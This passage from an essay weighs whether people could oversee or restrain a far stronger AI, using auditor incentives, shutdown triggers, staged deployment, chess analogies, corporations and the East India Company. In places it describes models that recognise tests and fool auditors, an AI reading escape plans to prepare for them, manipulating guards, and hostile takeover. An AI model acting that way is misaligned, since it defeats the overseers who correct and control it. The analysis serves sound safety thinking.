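The companies will also choose their own auditors, which is a known weakness. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. Some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less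 likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories polluted less.

The six companies could copy this arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. But there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe, whereas a pollution measurement is simple to repeat. A model that recognises its tests can also fool an honest auditor.

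### Slowing down, reversible steps and prepared decisions

Supervisors can be slower than an AI system and still act in time if they can make it wait. If a group needs two hours to respond to an alarm, it could require a two-hour delay before the system does anything irreversible, such as deleting records or sending a large payment. The delay would do little harm if the payment isn't due until next week. But a system that defends a hospital's computers against hackers can't wait two hours, so people would have to give it more freedom in the cases where mistakes are also most urgent to fix.

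After the July incident, AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests, tightened limits on the models' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). While testing was reduced, in early September, Anthropic released updated models and OpenAI announced the coming release of Astra. A pause in testing can therefore weaken supervision unless developers pause too.

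Reversible steps give people a chance to learn from mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends releasing systems in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring permission to be renewed periodically. A company might first let an AI system manage one warehouse out of a hundred and keep the old software ready. If the system fails, the other 99 warehouses are unaffected. During the trial, the company gives up most of the benefit and pays for two sets of software. It also learns little about a system that would misbehave only once it controlled all hundred warehouses.

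Deciding in advance what will trigger a shutdown can remove most of the delay. During a sudden fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds. A group of people could not have met and made that decision so quickly. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But many individual shares traded elsewhere without a common rule for pausing, and some continued to fall, a few to as little as one cent.

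Automatic rules also produce false alarms. Suppose an AI system does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of dangerous tasks but also goes off in 1 percent of harmless ones. The alarm will go off falsely about 1,000 times for every dangerous task it catches. If each alarm stops the system, people will soon want to switch the alarm off. If each one only sends an e-mail, staff may not act on it, just as Knight's staff did not act on theirs.

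AI companies have published little about what they would do if a system escaped their control. According to ZURB, an organisation called Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans, and OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five. Companies may be wary of the legal risk, since one that breaks a specific promise can face a claim for deceptive marketing. There is also a good reason for some secrecy, since an AI system that could read the plan could prepare for it. Companies could instead show their plans privately to an auditor.

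A plan that nobody has practised may fail when people need it. A company could switch off one of its AI systems on a quiet day, time how long this takes, and see which other services stop working. Each drill would interrupt paying customers, but that would do less harm than discovering in an emergency that the only person with the password is away.

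## What games and institutions can and cannot show

A company can rehearse switching off the AI systems it runs today, but not one that is far stronger than people at almost everything, so arguments about a contest with such a system rely on comparisons. People who expect humanity to lose often compare the contest to playing chess against a computer. More hopeful people reply that we mostly keep companies and governments in check, even though they can do far more than any individual.

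### The argument from games

In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15" and to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". The argument behind the chess comparison goes roughly like this:

1. In chess and Go, the best programs beat every person and every team that plays them on equal terms.
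2. General ability works like playing strength, so the side with much more of it gets its way.
3. Some future AI system will be as far ahead of people in general ability as Stockfish is in chess.
4. That system would therefore beat humanity, however well people coordinated.

Games provide good evidence that the best programs beat individual people. The evidence that they beat teams is much weaker, because the closest thing to a proper test is one game played by a team of five Go professionals. The evidence also covers only play on equal terms, since people have beaten top programs by starting with extra pieces or by exploiting a weakness. Whether AI will ever be that far ahead in general is a forecast that game results cannot settle. Most of the dispute is about whether general ability works like playing strength.

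### Does intelligence bring power?

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American benefits from other people's discoveries and has a whole society to trade with. Even within one society, intelligence seems to help rather little. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

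*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that during the Second World War Enrico Fermi helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but neither gained much political power, and Roosevelt and Churchill had no trouble staying in charge. However, Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win and weren't trying to replace their leaders, so their cases are weak evidence about a clever side that wants control for itself.

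Grace's point about shared knowledge doesn't clearly favour people either. AI systems learn from a great deal of what people have written down, and she guesses that they will be better than people at using it and at coordinating. Her argument about scale is more reassuring. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect one system that is somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society's engineers, though a company could run 100,000 copies of it.

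### Errors that nobody can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection to the chess comparison in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that chess rewards speed, while chance limits performance at many real tasks. They call the mistakes that chance makes unavoidable *irreducible error*. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best possible forecaster always predicts heads and is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who is right 59 percent of the time can't fall far behind a more intelligent rival. For the few real tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole system.

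AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that skills such as forecasting have limits but argues that there is no reason to place those limits at the human level. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting skill might have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020, each time mistaking the best performance so far for the best possible. AI drew level with professionals in the forecasting contests of 2026, but those results don't yet show whether the limit is near the human level.

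Chance can also protect the weaker side in a contest, though mainly in a short one. One reader of titotal's chess experiment thought that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive in life, because life is so much more complicated than chess. Another replied that when so much is uncertain, the advantage shows only on average over a very long time.

An AI system with a small advantage over people would generally do better in many small conflicts than in one big one. If it wins each round 55 percent of the time, people have a 45 percent chance of winning a single round. If the winner is whoever takes most of 101 independent rounds, their chance falls to about 16 percent, and with 1,001 rounds it is less than 0.1 percent. Real rounds aren't independent, since a side that loses early usually has less to fight with later, so early luck matters more than this calculation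 suggests.

Besides, a strong side can often do without predictions. For example, nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day next winter, but central heating lets people keep their homes warm whatever it turns out to be.

### Moves that people don't know exist

A chess program can only make legal moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a player in a real room can also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or secretly switch the pieces. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia with many articles about AI safety.) The real world offers far more options than any game, and the stronger side may know about some that its opponents have never imagined.

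In the extreme case, a system is *strongly uncontainable*, relative to some group of people, if it can use facts they don't know to make plans that they wouldn't expect to work even after seeing them. If we asked people in the tenth century how to cool a house, they might suggest building it somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even if we gave them exact drawings of one, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

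Organising those people better wouldn't have helped much, because a vote or a discussion can combine what the members know, but none of them knew this. They could still have tested a finished air conditioner by turning it on and feeling the cold air. Supervisors who can safely try out a system's inventions are therefore much better off than people in a contest, who may first learn of an invention when the system uses it against them.

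Some subjects probably hold more such surprises than others. We know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no system, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with chemical reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and people have often been surprised by new ways to manipulate one another. A group supervising a stronger AI may therefore have good reason to trust its physical locks, but it has less reason to trust that its guards can't be manipulated.

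Yudkowsky's comparison between centuries also gives the stronger side a thousand years of accumulated equipment. A modern army would arrive in the eleventh century with tanks and fuel, while a single modern engineer with nothing would struggle to build even an air conditioner. An AI system would at first depend on other people's factories and laboratories, and it would need time. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". Understanding AI replies that living things are so complex that even a superintelligence would have to test its designs, and experiments are slow. Slow experiments are a good reason to doubt the one-week guess, but not to expect that the system would never succeed.

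People can also make unexpected moves that Stockfish's opponents cannot make in a chess game, such as cutting the power, changing the law or refusing to trade.

### Would a superhuman planner have much advantage?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it would be much better at leading a company or a country:

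1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more the outcome depends on chance and on other people's choices. Beyond some point, elaborate models do no better than simple rules, as in weather forecasting.
2. Superior thinking therefore helps less with a strategy that takes years than with work that people can judge when it is finished, such as the design of a bridge.
3. AI systems that have only short-term goals can do most of the useful work, so people can use them without creating a long-term planner.
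4. A hostile AI with long-term plans would then face people who have capable AI engineers and advisers of their own, and its remaining advantage in planning would be small.

Barak and Edelman support the claim about planning with the test scores of Swedish men who entered the army and later held elite jobs. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

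The same data also provide evidence for the opposite view, because scores rise with company size. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average. But boards choose executives for their contacts and experience as well as their intelligence, and all of these people were within the normal human range, so we can't tell from the data what a much larger difference in ability would do.

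One reader objected that a hostile AI needs only one long plan to work, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. Another pointed out that scientists also follow long programmes, as when one mathematician outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture and another completed it years later.

A system might also gain a large long-term advantage without any long-range prediction. If a company run by AI plans only a month ahead but makes slightly better decisions than an equally large rival, and so grows 2 percent faster every month, it will be about eleven times as large as the rival after ten years.

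Barak and Edelman could answer that a human-led company with equally good AI engineers would grow just as fast. That may be true, but their conclusion would then depend more on whether people have good tools than on how unpredictable the world is. Understanding AI states this condition explicitly, as the question of whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best. People have a fair chance if the two systems are close in ability, but if the gap is large, they are in the position of the grandmaster who played Stockfish with help from an older program.

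### Features that help both sides

Critics of the chess comparison usually list the ways in which chess favours the machine. Both players know the rules, see the whole board and start with equal pieces, so even a small difference in skill can be decisive. But some of the same features also protect people:

| Feature of chess and Go | How it helps the machine | How it helps people |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are fixed | Nobody can unplug it or change the rules during a game | It can't invent a new kind of move |
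| Every move is visible | It can calculate ahead without guessing what is hidden | They know a contest is under way and can study every move |
| The game can start again | It can learn from millions of practice games | They can lose, look for a weakness and try again |

Practice has an especially large effect. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and learning from the results, but this took more than two decades, a pace Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the danger of putting unfinished cars on real roads.

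Long plans are even harder to learn by trial and error. Barak and Edelman consider a system that gets a reward only at the end of a task and can reach a dead end at any step. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being a dead end, 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about four in 100,000 get through 1,000, so the system would have hardly any successes to learn from. Unlike in a game, it also can't return to an earlier position and try something else.

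A bid for control of the world would be much harder to practise than chess, although an AI system could still rehearse parts of it, such as breaking into computers, and people would lack practice too. Breaking into a computer is a lot like chess, because the rules are exact, failed attempts can have few consequences and success is easy to recognise. Winning an election or rebuilding an industry is much less like chess. The record of games is therefore a good reason to expect people to lose a hacking contest against a far stronger system, but a weaker reason to expect them to lose other kinds of contest.

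### The argument from companies and states

The hopeful comparison can be set out in the same way:

1. Companies and states can do things that no individual could, and their goals often differ from those of the people around them.
2. Individuals, courts, voters and rivals have still kept most of them within limits.
3. People can therefore restrain something that outperforms each of them, and might be able to restrain a far stronger AI system too.

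Robert Miles notes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that some people who make the comparison are not reassured by it and conclude that companies themselves need much tighter control.

To test the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity, Grace replaces the AI systems in it with companies. Companies pursue goals, those goals don't match humanity's, and companies are more capable than individuals, so it seems to follow that they will wipe us out or take control of the future. Hardly anyone believes this. Companies might be less dangerous because they consist of people, aren't intelligent enough or don't pursue their goals consistently. Grace replies that people who make the argument about AI should then say so and show that AI systems will be different.

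*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace's corporations are too weak an example, since the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. States also have a much worse record. Stalin's government killed millions of Soviet citizens, and no court or election stopped it. Including states makes it harder to claim that people reliably restrain powerful organisations, though humanity has survived all of them so far.

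AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* regards companies as superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to Bostrom's collective kind. Companies can design airliners because that work divides into parts. But according to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Microsoft probably couldn't have played Go much better in 2010 than its best individual player. The article also argues that company strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies often make worse strategic decisions than their chief executives would alone. If so, people who restrain companies have rarely faced a strategist much better than themselves.

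### When outsiders can't see a mistake

Critics of the comparison also say that companies lack a property called *efficiency*, which they expect a superintelligence to have. It doesn't mean low cost or little waste here. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two kinds, each relative to an observer and within a particular subject:

- A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you have no way of knowing in advance that its estimate will be too high.
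- A system is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would achieve its goals better than the one it chooses.

If *U* measures how well an outcome satisfies the system's own goals, and *s*\* is the strategy it chooses, instrumental efficiency means that

$$E[U(s^*)] \ge E[U(s)]$$

for every strategy *s* that you can think of within that subject. *E* stands for the average over everything that might happen.

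The share prices of large companies are close to epistemically efficient. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict that a given price will rise by 10 percent over the next month. For an ordinary chess player, Stockfish is close to instrumentally efficient. When it makes a move that looks bad, the player should assume the move is better than it looks.

Even Stockfish isn't efficient relative to everyone, though. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the game ends under the rule against fifty moves without progress.

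Companies are much further from efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. The investors had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it continued for years. People who restrain companies can often see the mistakes those companies make.

An unsigned comment on Arbital argues that this difference matters less than it seems. A system can be dangerous without being better than people in every way, and the problem of keeping it safe doesn't suddenly change when it becomes efficient. KataGo beat professionals for years despite a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Visible mistakes in an AI system's plans would therefore be poor evidence that people could defeat it.

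An efficient system makes the best of the options it has, but it may still not win. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives noughts and crosses as an example. People can therefore restrain an efficient system by limiting its options, if they know what those options are, but they can't count on it to overlook an option that they can see.

### People who can refuse or inform

Companies are also easier to restrain because they need people to carry out their plans. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people, who might balk at a plan that would kill them too. Courts can also punish managers personally, so managers who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison while most of the profit went to other people.

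Employees can also tell outsiders what their company is doing, and a reader quoted in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* says this makes it very hard for large companies to keep a massive conspiracy secret. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a plan, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one reveals it that year is over 99 percent.

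In practice it can take much longer. Employees who are paid by the same company, advised by the same lawyer and afraid of being sued don't decide independently whether to speak out. American cigarette companies publicly disputed the dangers of smoking for decades, despite what their own researchers had found. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at one of them, didn't go on national television to describe what he knew until 1996.

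Copies of one AI model may be even less independent. If 1,000 copies always made the same choice, the chance that any would reveal the plan would be 0.5 percent, the same as for one copy. Supervisors could train AI systems to report one another, or use models from rival companies as monitors. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that even some fairly extreme forecasts include several competing AIs that become more dangerous over years, which would give people many chances to catch one.

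People are also easier to confine than software. A fence can keep an employee in one place, but AI Impacts notes that physical barriers are less likely to control digital systems. Software can be copied, so confining an AI system in one country might leave a copy running in another, a problem courts don't face when they imprison a company's director.

### Parliament and the East India Company

The East India Company, more than most companies, resembled the kind of AI system people fear. It had its own army and tax revenue, and it knew far more about its activities than the people who were supposed to supervise it.

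Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. In 1757 the Company's troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. A letter between London and Bengal took about six months, so Parliament and even the Company's directors often learned of decisions too late to reverse them. The Company continued to collect land tax during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million.

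Parliament imposed serious controls on the East India Company only after the Company ran short of money and asked for help in 1772. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta. The act also required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of the Company's political and military decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading business in 1833. In 1858, after a large rebellion in India, the British government took over the Company's territories and army.

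Insiders helped Parliament scrutinize the Company. William Bolts, a former employee whom the Company had deported from Bengal, published an attack on its conduct in 1772. Philip Francis, a member of the Bengal council, later gave the politician Edmund Burke material for the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general. But the Company had allies in Parliament, where many members owned its shares, and it helped defeat a stricter bill in 1783. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

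The British Parliament did gain control over the East India Company, which was better informed and had its own army. But it took 85 years from the first major act to the end of Company rule, and Parliament had advantages that people might not have over an AI system. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter and sometimes to lend it money. Its directors lived in London, where courts could reach them, and did not want to overthrow the British state. An AI system would be in a somewhat similar position only while it still needed people's electricity and permission.

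The people of Bengal, who had no votes in Britain, had a very different experience. At Plassey in 1757, the Company had about 3,000 soldiers and Bengal's ruler had perhaps 50,000. But the Company had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and much of the ruler's army did not fight. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler. It didn't need to be more intelligent than the people of Bengal, because some of them were willing to help it.
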